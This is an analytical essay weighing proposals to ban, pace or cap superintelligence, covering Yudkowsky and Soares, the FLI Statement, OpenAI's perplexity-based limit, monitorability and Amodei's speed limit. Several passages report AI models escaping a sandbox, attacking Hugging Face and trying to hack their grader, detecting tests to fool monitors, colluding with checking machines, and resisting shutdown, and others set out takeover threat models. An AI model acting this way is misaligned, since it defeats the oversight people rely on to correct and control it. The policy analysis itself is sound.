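A person could reject all five premises and still want a permanent ban. Even if the car were always right about the gym, and similar machines chose everyone's job and drafted every law with excellent results, some people would rather make these decisions themselves and risk mistakes, and safety research would not change their minds.

But people already leave many decisions to pilots, surgeons and central bankers without feeling that they have lost control of their lives, partly because they can take those decisions back. Yampolskiy wants an "undo" button for any decision to put AI in control. People would have less reason to fear handing decisions to a superintelligence that reliably stepped down when asked. They might still become unable to manage without it, as Butler warned in 1863, and a working undo button would then be useless.

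### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. Both have spent years on the alignment problem and do not think it is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes an older remark by Yudkowsky that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if researchers had 200 years and no penalty for failure. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is about what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding. The argument runs roughly as follows:

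1. Developers grow AI models by training them and do not understand the results well enough to choose their aims.
2. Training a model to succeed at hard tasks teaches it to pursue goals persistently, because that is how hard tasks get done.
3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers wanted. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that provide none.
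4. Very few of the goals it might have would be best served by keeping people alive. People use resources, and they might build a rival machine.
5. In a conflict with people, a superintelligence would win.
6. Developers cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone, so they would have to succeed the first time.

Few researchers dispute the first step. The third is more controversial, because evolution could not plan ahead, whereas developers can examine a model and retrain it when they dislike what they find. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that machines could learn what people value from the vast record of human behaviour. Today's models seem to understand human wishes fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine can know what people want without wanting it too. They are right, but this shows only that training could go wrong, not that it nearly always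 will.

The fourth step is also uncertain. A machine that cared about people even slightly might leave them a small share of enormous wealth. But it might also care about them as a collector cares about butterflies, in a way people would hate.

Critics of the sixth step can say that AI is improving gradually, so developers can learn from the failures of weaker models. When OpenAI's model escaped from its sandbox in September, the company noticed and paused. But a method that works on a model too weak to defeat its developers may fail on one strong enough to do so, and nobody can check this without taking the risk.

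The argument makes disaster plausible, though less certain than the book's title implies. A conditional prohibition does not require certainty. Someone who put the risk at one in ten would still have good reason to wait if waiting could reduce it, so it matters whether alignment research is likely to succeed. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher Tobias Baumann, who thought it was, because funding would increase greatly once the problem became obvious and researchers needed only one method that worked. Baumann put the chance of success at about 80%, after allowing for the views of people more pessimistic than he was. That estimate leaves a one in five chance of failure, but it is also a good reason to expect that a prohibition would end.

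### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition, to be lifted only once there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in.

The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Prince Harry. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported 32,214 signatures soon after the launch. By late July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign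 group Ekō. Since anyone can sign, the total is weak evidence of expert opinion, but the list shows that opposition is not confined to one political party.

The Statement is narrower than the institute's letter of March 2023, which asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Statement would not restrict present models. Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Legally it would be a ban until the conditions were met, but Russell is right that it resembles the rule for new medicines, which nobody may sell until the manufacturer has shown they are safe. In February 2026 the British peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the United Kingdom to lead the way to an international agreement on similar terms (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*).

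### Could scientists agree without building it?

The Statement requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely. A safe method would not be enough, since a careless company might not use it. Experts would also have to agree about who would build the machine and who would supervise the builders.

The Statement also does not specify how broad the consensus must be or whose opinion counts. Researchers at frontier labs have a financial interest in going ahead, while many safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried. Surveys of the two groups could produce very different results.

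Joy recounts that before the first atomic test, a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The test went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. The physicists could estimate this risk because they understood the relevant physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained model will behave.

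Even the signatories differ over what would satisfy them. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through accident or misuse, a standard that few useful tools meet. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would accept a very low risk.

Without a theory, experts would have to rely on tests. If a machine passed 1,000 tests in a row, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar cases. A machine that made millions of important decisions a day would need to be far more reliable than that. Experts also couldn't test a superintelligence without first building one, and results from weaker machines might not apply to it.

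The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a related objection when the Statement appeared. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he did not understand how existing research could proceed under it. Bostrom's plan to build a system and study it before deployment would face the same problem.

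Supporters can reply that a lot of research, such as studying how models work internally, needs only existing models. If that research turned out not to be enough, the ban would never end. Supporters who want superintelligence eventually therefore need to say how powerful a system researchers would be allowed to build for testing.

### What would count as public buy-in?

The second condition gives the public a veto even over a safe superintelligence. People might reject one because they fear for their jobs or don't want to live alongside it. The Statement therefore gives some weight to people's wish to stay in charge, which also motivates supporters of a permanent ban, but it lets people change their minds.

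A bare majority in one opinion poll would hardly be "strong" support for something irreversible. Support that lasted several years, and through more than one vote, would be better evidence. It should also come after the scientific consensus, because people cannot give informed consent to a risk that no expert can estimate. Companies could also try to manufacture public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers colleagues saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let them build it.

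A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few did. But a printing press could not have killed everyone, and people could learn from early mistakes with cars.

### Miotti's case against slowing down

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he argued that AI is improving far faster than anyone's understanding of it, and cited Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. He added that even if a brilliant scientist solved the problem, another company or country could rush ahead without using the solution. In September, after Amodei and others had called for slower progress, he wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing" to reduce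 the threat.

That goes too far, since slower progress could give researchers time to catch up, as Amodei hopes. Miotti's claim is more defensible if he means that a speed limit alone would only postpone the danger, because developers who obeyed it would eventually reach superintelligence whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

Besides limiting the speed of AI development, Amodei's November proposals would let a government block models it judged unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The most important detail is how the rules apply when the evidence is unclear. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, the evidence will usually be unclear,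 and a rule that blocks only models regulators find unsafe would let most models through. Requiring agreement that a model is safe would stop them.

Campaigners do not always distinguish a permanent ban from a conditional one. Bills are now before lawmakers in London and Washington, and the American one combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

Miotti's definition is also a problem. He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". On that definition, a machine that people could control would not be a superintelligence, so any company that trusted its own safeguards could say the ban did not apply to it. A better ban would define superintelligence by what it can do, as the Statement does, and make proof of control a condition for permission.

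### Tools without agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep powerful AI but give up the kind that could replace people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may outperform any scientist at that task, but it can do nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but it needs a person to prompt each response. Aguirre would allow systems like these and forbid those that are strong in all three respects.

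Autonomy is the hardest of the three to regulate, because users can add it themselves. Melo and colleagues explain that developers can turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, and that guarantees about a single answer may not hold for the loop. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, but a user could restart the agent. A ban on autonomous general systems would therefore have to limit how capable general models become, or keep the most capable ones away from the public. Such a ban might also take away products that companies already depend on, such as the agents OpenAI's researchers use.

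Restricting generality is also difficult. Yampolskiy recommends building many powerful but narrow systems because each would be easier to control. But he adds that together they "may act as an AGI", so a company might combine permitted systems into the kind of general system it was forbidden to train.

A vague boundary can still be worth having. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball rightly replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Inspectors can check a child's age on a birth certificate, but they have no comparable document for a program's autonomy. Missing a single dangerous program could also put all of humanity at risk, which is not true of missing one working child. Lawmakers could allow for this by drawing the line well short of the danger, but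 they would then also forbid some harmless and useful systems.

### Cures and defences

The main objection to any ban is that it would deprive people of cures and of protection against other dangers. Many of the Statement's signatories reply that AI tools are enough. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants companies to develop, as fast as they can, tools that help cure diseases.

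For some diseases this is likely true, since a program that designs drugs need not also be able to run a company. It is less clear for problems that involve the whole world. Alfonseca and colleagues think that help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will require machines too general for present methods to prove safe. Ageing may be a similar problem, since it affects every organ. If narrow tools would take decades longer than a superintelligence to find the cures, then under a ban people would die who could have been saved, and its supporters should say so. Joy came close to saying so, in an argument that healthy people may accept more easily than dying people. He wrote that people should not pursue near-immortality without counting the added risk of extinction, and that a world built on concern for others might be a better ideal anyway.

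Miotti says that a ban would still allow other military uses of AI. He also argues that a superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it. This second argument is convincing if nobody could control the machine. But a government that thought it had an even chance of controlling one might build it anyway, especially if it believed that a rival was close to building one.

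Safe superintelligence might also protect people from dangers unrelated to AI, and a permanent ban would give up much more of that protection than a temporary one. Suppose those dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and a safe superintelligence could remove them. A 30-year ban would then expose people to an extra risk of about 0.3%, and a thousand-year ban to one of nearly 10%. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to believe either that no superintelligence will ever be safe enough, which nobody has shown, or that human self-government is worth a risk of that size.

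## The case for a limit that rises with human ability

Some people favor a middle course between hurrying to build superintelligence and banning it. They would let machines become smarter than people, but only by a margin that people can still oversee. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed this in the post of 30 November 2026. OpenAI wants frontier labs to agree on two principles. The first is a relative limit, a ceiling on how smart machines may become compared with people. The second is a series of capability thresholds, measured levels of ability that developers may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The ceiling could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

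If the first limit were low enough, this proposal and the Statement on Superintelligence would forbid the same machines for a while. They would differ later because OpenAI would allow each small step once people could oversee it, while the Statement sets one pair of conditions for superintelligence as a whole.

Altman also values human control for its own sake. Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep dogs and horses, and Altman says he does not want to be a Labrador, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He wants people to keep making decisions and inventing things, and he rejects even a gradual handover of control to AI.

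### Why alignment might not be enough

OpenAI does not explain why people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine, but the reasoning is probably something like this:

1. To control a machine, people must be able to notice when it does something they do not want, and correct it.
2. The further a machine exceeds people, the less of what it does they can judge.
3. Past some gap, people can only accept or reject its advice blindly.
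4. People should keep real control, so they should keep the gap smaller than that.

Suppose a government asks a perfectly aligned machine to reform its pensions. The machine offers three plans and recommends the second. The ministers cannot follow its reasoning, but it has always been right before, so they approve the second plan. They would have approved either of the others if the machine had recommended it. Their approval therefore made no difference to the result, even though the machine obeyed them.

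A perfectly aligned machine might avoid this. It would know if the ministers wanted to decide for themselves, and it could tell them that one plan favours the young and another the old without taking them through the calculations. The argument is stronger when people aren't sure that the machine is aligned, because a limit helps protect them if they are wrong. If a machine only slightly better than its makers has a bad aim, they have some chance of spotting it in its plans, but if the machine is far better, a harmful plan and a brilliant one may look the same to them.

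### How people control experts

People often control others who know far more than they do. An airline's shareholders could not run it, but they can read its audited accounts, compare its profits with its rivals' and dismiss its managers. A patient cannot judge where a surgeon should cut, but can look up survival rates, get a second opinion or refuse the operation. So step 3 does not follow directly from step 2, because people can judge results without understanding the reasoning behind them.

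These checks sometimes fail. A public inquiry found that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery in Bristol, England, between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical hospital. The parents had no way of knowing this, but Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, collected the figures and raised the alarm. But at the American energy company Enron, managers hid the company's debts from shareholders, and the auditors approved the accounts.

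In both cases, the people who owned the company or agreed to the operation depended on other experts to check the work honestly. No person could check the work of a machine that outperformed everyone, so other machines would have to do it, and they might side with the machine they were checking. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes the agents as sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the program that graded them.

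The comparison fails in other ways too. A manager, unlike a superintelligence, can go to prison. A surgeon's superior skill may be limited to surgery, but a superintelligence would be better than its owners at everything, including persuading them not to switch it off. Shareholders can also usually find another manager who is about as good, whereas people who had come to depend on a superintelligence might have nothing to replace it with.

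These cases give some support to a limit, but they suggest that it should depend on whether the checks still work. A difference in intelligence matters mainly because it tends to defeat those checks.

### What perplexity measures

To enforce a ceiling, labs need a way to measure how capable a model is. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using an old measure called perplexity in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first "pretrain" a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before.

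At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the correct one a probability p, its surprise is −ln p, which is small when p is close to 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over all N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N].

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance scores 4, the same as picking at random from four tokens. A model that gives the right token a one-in-two chance half the time and a one-in-eight chance the other half also scores 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, but no model can reach that on real text because most sentences could continue in several ways.

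OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average surprise. It measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last two columns of the table convert the published figures, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical chance given to the right token |
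|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that a model's new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later training mostly draws them out. Ordinary tests also stop being useful once models can pass them, but perplexity has allowed comparisons over many years. He worries that AI could discover much better methods of pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results. He therefore wants labs to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until monitoring reaches a definite milestone.

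### Can it show how far a machine exceeds a person?

A relative limit needs a human score to compare with the machine's, and OpenAI gives none. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people predict the next token in a text, as the models do. The people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was much less capable than the first ChatGPT. By this measure, machines passed people years ago, when they were still worse at nearly everything people care about, so nobody could use it to set a limit a little above human ability.

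Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If labs had agreed in 2023 to keep perplexity from falling more than slightly below GPT-4's, they could still have made most of the progress of those years.

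Comparing different companies' models is also hard, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 1,000 bits to encode it. If one divides the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 400, they need 2 and 2.5 bits per token. Their perplexities are then 2², or 4, and 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so the second looks much worse. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text and the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte of text in future, which would remove this distortion.

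Equal improvements in score also do not mean equal gains in ability. Nobody knows the lowest score possible on real text, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. He also admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Perplexity could still be useful as a warning. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to track and to build limits around. A lab could agree to stop at 0.70 without knowing how that compares with a person. That limit would be a capability threshold, which is OpenAI's second principle, but the first principle would still lack a measure.

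### Monitorability

OpenAI suggests monitorability as the condition for passing the first threshold, which comes closer to measuring the gap. Monitorability is how well people can still follow and check what a model is doing and why, so it depends on both the model and the people. It can fall as models improve and rise as researchers build better tools.

Labs now rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A person or another model can read it and look for signs of cheating. According to Business Today, Brockman says this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of the milestone he has in mind. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, in which case a monitor that works in tests could fail in ordinary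 use.

The required standard would be very high. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones. The monitor would still miss about one harmful action every ten days. If it raised a false alarm on 1% of the harmless actions, people would have about 10,000 alarms to check every day. They would probably need machines to sort the alarms, and someone would have to check those machines.

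People may also be able to follow what a machine does without being able to control it. An airline passenger might see everything the pilot does through an open cockpit door and still be unable to land the plane. A threshold based on monitorability would therefore also have to require that people can stop the machine when they see something wrong.

### No number, inspector or penalty

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that did not. Pachocki's milestone is just as vague. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that he does not specify how anyone would measure it or who would verify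 it.

OpenAI was more specific three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap how much AI capability could grow each year. It also called for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict their use.

Altman calls the new proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, which is a fair description of a first step. But without a number, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's best model is already over the limit, and a company can endorse the limit without giving anything up.

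### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei wants to limit how quickly machines improve. In his September essay, he says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The time would go to alignment, testing, more careful operations and research into what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

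Amodei's proposed law would secure some of that time by making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

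The wait would matter most if progress became explosive. If each generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be only about four generations a year, however fast the work became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

Häggström uses a different calculation to show how little a 14-day wait would achieve. He supposes that AI would escape control after six more generations, so six waits would delay disaster by 84 days. On the same assumption, the legal wait would delay it by 12 to 18 months, roughly what Amodei asks for. Häggström's objection is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's promise than against what Amodei wants from Congress. Häggström also thinks a company on course to destroy the world should accept any available delay without waiting for its rivals.

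A company could weaken the rule by dividing one large improvement into several that each seemed too small to count as significant, or by using its previous model to keep improving the next one during the wait. It would also have to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. Amodei would address such problems by placing independent evaluators inside the labs, with access like that of employees. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

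Even a strictly enforced speed limit would only delay the day when machines got too far ahead of people for people to oversee them. Amodei also proposes safety thresholds, which closely resemble OpenAI's second principle and would do more than the delay to keep machines under human control.

### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman is more concerned with how much freedom machines have than with how intelligent they are. In January 2026 he argued that the industry was paying too much attention to alignment and too little to containment, by which he means setting and enforcing boundaries on an AI system. "You can’t steer something you can’t control," he wrote in a post reported in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). His alternative is "humanist superintelligence", AI that solves particular problems in fields such as medicine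 and clean energy without exceeding people at everything. He says Microsoft will "happily trade some autonomy for control", according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*.

A machine that exceeded people in only one field would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, so calling it one is misleading. The idea is close to Aguirre's proposal to keep powerful tools and give up autonomous general systems, and in both, the boundary is hard to draw. Microsoft's main example is a medical system that solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases, against about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without textbooks or colleagues, so the gap in an ordinary hospital would be smaller. The system was specialised in its use, but its best version ran on o3, a general model from OpenAI that could do many other things. Microsoft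 now trains general models of its own, including MAI-2 Base.

Suleyman's position is clearer on autonomy. He opposes building a "silicon species" that sets its own goals and competes with people for resources, and he rejects proposals to let AI systems own assets as legal persons, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. A government could enforce these limits without measuring intelligence. An AI that could own money could pay for its own computers, which would make it much harder to switch off.

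He also criticises Anthropic for training Claude on the idea that it might deserve moral consideration, because he thinks this could make later models resist being shut down. He is certain that AI is not conscious. If he is wrong, keeping machines permanently subordinate could do them a serious injustice, although that would not make it safe to free them from human control.

Suleyman and OpenAI agree about openness. He says labs that want to coordinate on safety must tell third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

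### Raising human ability

OpenAI's ceiling would also rise if people became more capable. Altman's post on the subject, reproduced by NDTV Profit, does not say how that might happen. Better education could count, but Altman has long been interested in merging people with machines. In "The Merge", a 2017 blog post, he argued that this was probably the best outcome people could hope for, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and it would be better for people and machines to be on one team. OpenAI has since invested in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded to connect brains with computers.

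De Garis's Cyborgs also hoped to avoid a war by merging with machines. Merging would also appeal to advocates of a relative limit because people could have more capable machines without giving up control of them. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, argues that people mainly need a faster connection, since they take in information quickly but send it out slowly, through speech and typing. In January 2024 Neuralink put its first implant into a person, a paralysed man who could then move a computer cursor by thought. The implant helped him greatly, but it restored an ability that most people already have.

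A faster connection between brain and computer may not help much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing or playing a video game. If the brain is that slow, an implant that could carry a million bits a second would leave most of its capacity unused. An implant might instead add memory or do some of the reasoning, but nobody yet knows how to make the brain use such additions as its own.

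Machines can also improve much faster than brains. Suppose the law let machines reach ten times human ability on some agreed scale, and implants raised human ability by 2% a year. The limit would double every 35 years. Developers who could double machine ability every year would use up each doubling in one year and then wait 34 years for the next. A limit that rose this slowly would be almost as strict as a fixed one, and companies would press governments to loosen it.

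Changing what counts as human ability could loosen the limit. Someone who uses an AI model can do more than either could alone, so if the law measured people with their tools, every improvement in the machines would also raise the limit on them, and it would never take effect. An implant connected to an AI model raises the same problem, because most of the person's improvement would come from the model. To be useful, the limit would have to compare machines with what people can understand and check for themselves.

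Some people doubt that a mostly artificial mind would still be human. Suppose someone's brain and implant contribute equally to their thinking at first, and the implant's contribution doubles every year. After ten years, the brain would do about a thousandth of the work. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person who merged with AI might not survive, even if the resulting being remembered their life. Advocates can reply that people already change almost completely between infancy and old age, and that a notebook or phone can become part of how someone thinks. If the change were slow enough, there might be no moment at which the person disappeared.

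That reply may be right about survival but not about control. If the implant did nearly all the thinking, it would shape what the person wanted, and its makers could change those wishes with a software update. People who refused implants would have no more control over their enhanced neighbours than over machines of the same ability.

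## The case that the question is badly posed

Everyone discussed so far, from de Garis to Altman, assumes that machines could pass people in intelligence and that it matters a great deal whether they do. Some critics reject this. They say that intelligence is not the kind of thing in which one being can overtake another, that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to manage it, or that talk of godlike machines mainly helps the companies that build AI. Someone could accept any one of these objections without the others.

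### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Warnings about superintelligence often come with a diagram that places species along a single line of intelligence, with AI about to far surpass people. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that this diagram is confused, because nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone to measure it on one scale. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, says the idea of an intelligence explosion assumes, among other things, that a single number can capture intelligence.

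Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, goes further. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, his July 2026 reply in Persuasion to Miotti's call for a treaty, describes intelligence as a subjective judgment like "beauty" or "virtue". He relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several intelligences, including musical, spatial and interpersonal ones. Gardner's theory is weak support, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and many psychologists think the theory lacks evidence. Even if Kaplan is wrong about people, he could be right about machines, whose abilities need not be correlated.

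Suppose a machine scores 95 on tests of proving theorems, 90 on writing software and 30 on choosing research projects, while the best human experts score 60, 68 and 82. If all three tests count equally, the machine is slightly ahead, with an average of 72 against 70. If choosing projects counts double, the experts lead by 73 to 61. Which is more intelligent therefore depends on how much each skill matters. But if the machine's lowest score rose from 30 to 85, it would be ahead under any weighting. The usual definition of superintelligence describes something close to that case, so it does not require a single scale of intelligence.

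The models of 2026 fall between the two cases, because they do well in many fields at once but are still weak at designing research. Kaplan's comparison with beauty looks too strong, since a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A commenter on his essay gave a good answer to it, asking what his point about beauty had to do with anything when AI was plainly becoming more capable across a wide range of fields.

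Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they say that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they think the proper comparison is between AI and people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

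A machine can hardly outperform a person who is using the same machine. A person with a chess program can always play the move it suggests, so the pair should do about as well as the program alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the person adds almost nothing. If running a company or a war became like chess, people with AI would still match the AI, but only by doing what it recommended, like the ministers who approve a pension plan they cannot understand.

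Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to turn out like chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. One reason is that some events are largely random. Nobody, however clever, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, and if elections are a little like coins, extra intelligence soon stops helping. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human forecasting depends on training, data and tools, which can all improve.

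These are useful predictions, though people could argue about what would refute them. An AI that raised more for charity than professional fundraisers would probably not count as a refutation, because people often give to charity willingly. Neither prediction covers hacking or AI research, where randomness seems to matter less and people have more reason to worry.

Part of the objection would hold even if machines led on every test. A machine gets power when people connect it to a bank account or a weapon, or leave it a way to take control of one. A high score does not give it that power. A law would also have to name particular abilities and kinds of access, because it could not express "how much smarter than people" as one number.

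### Slow adoption and ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be very large but to take decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model removes only some of the delays. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around it.

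AI shows some of the same delays. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Mistakes slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew.

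Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness lets people keep control. Organisations try a new system on minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Engineers can also limit a system without first perfecting its aims, for example by giving it access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, or having it stop automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what machines do, as machines do more of the other work.

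They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements all but ruled out a collision. But astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas people might not learn how a superintelligence behaves until they had built one. A risk that is speculative in this sense can also still be large.

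### The "normal technology" view in 2026

The economic half of the argument has held up fairly well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. He agrees that it has changed the American labour market slowly, with unemployment still below 5% and average economic growth. He is much more worried about cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

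In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs without protecting a hospital from hackers. They rely instead on resilience to deal with misuse, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. For instance, governments could help schools and power companies find flaws in their software and screen orders for synthetic biology. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders learned to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rougher transition this time and admit that the American government has done little to prepare.

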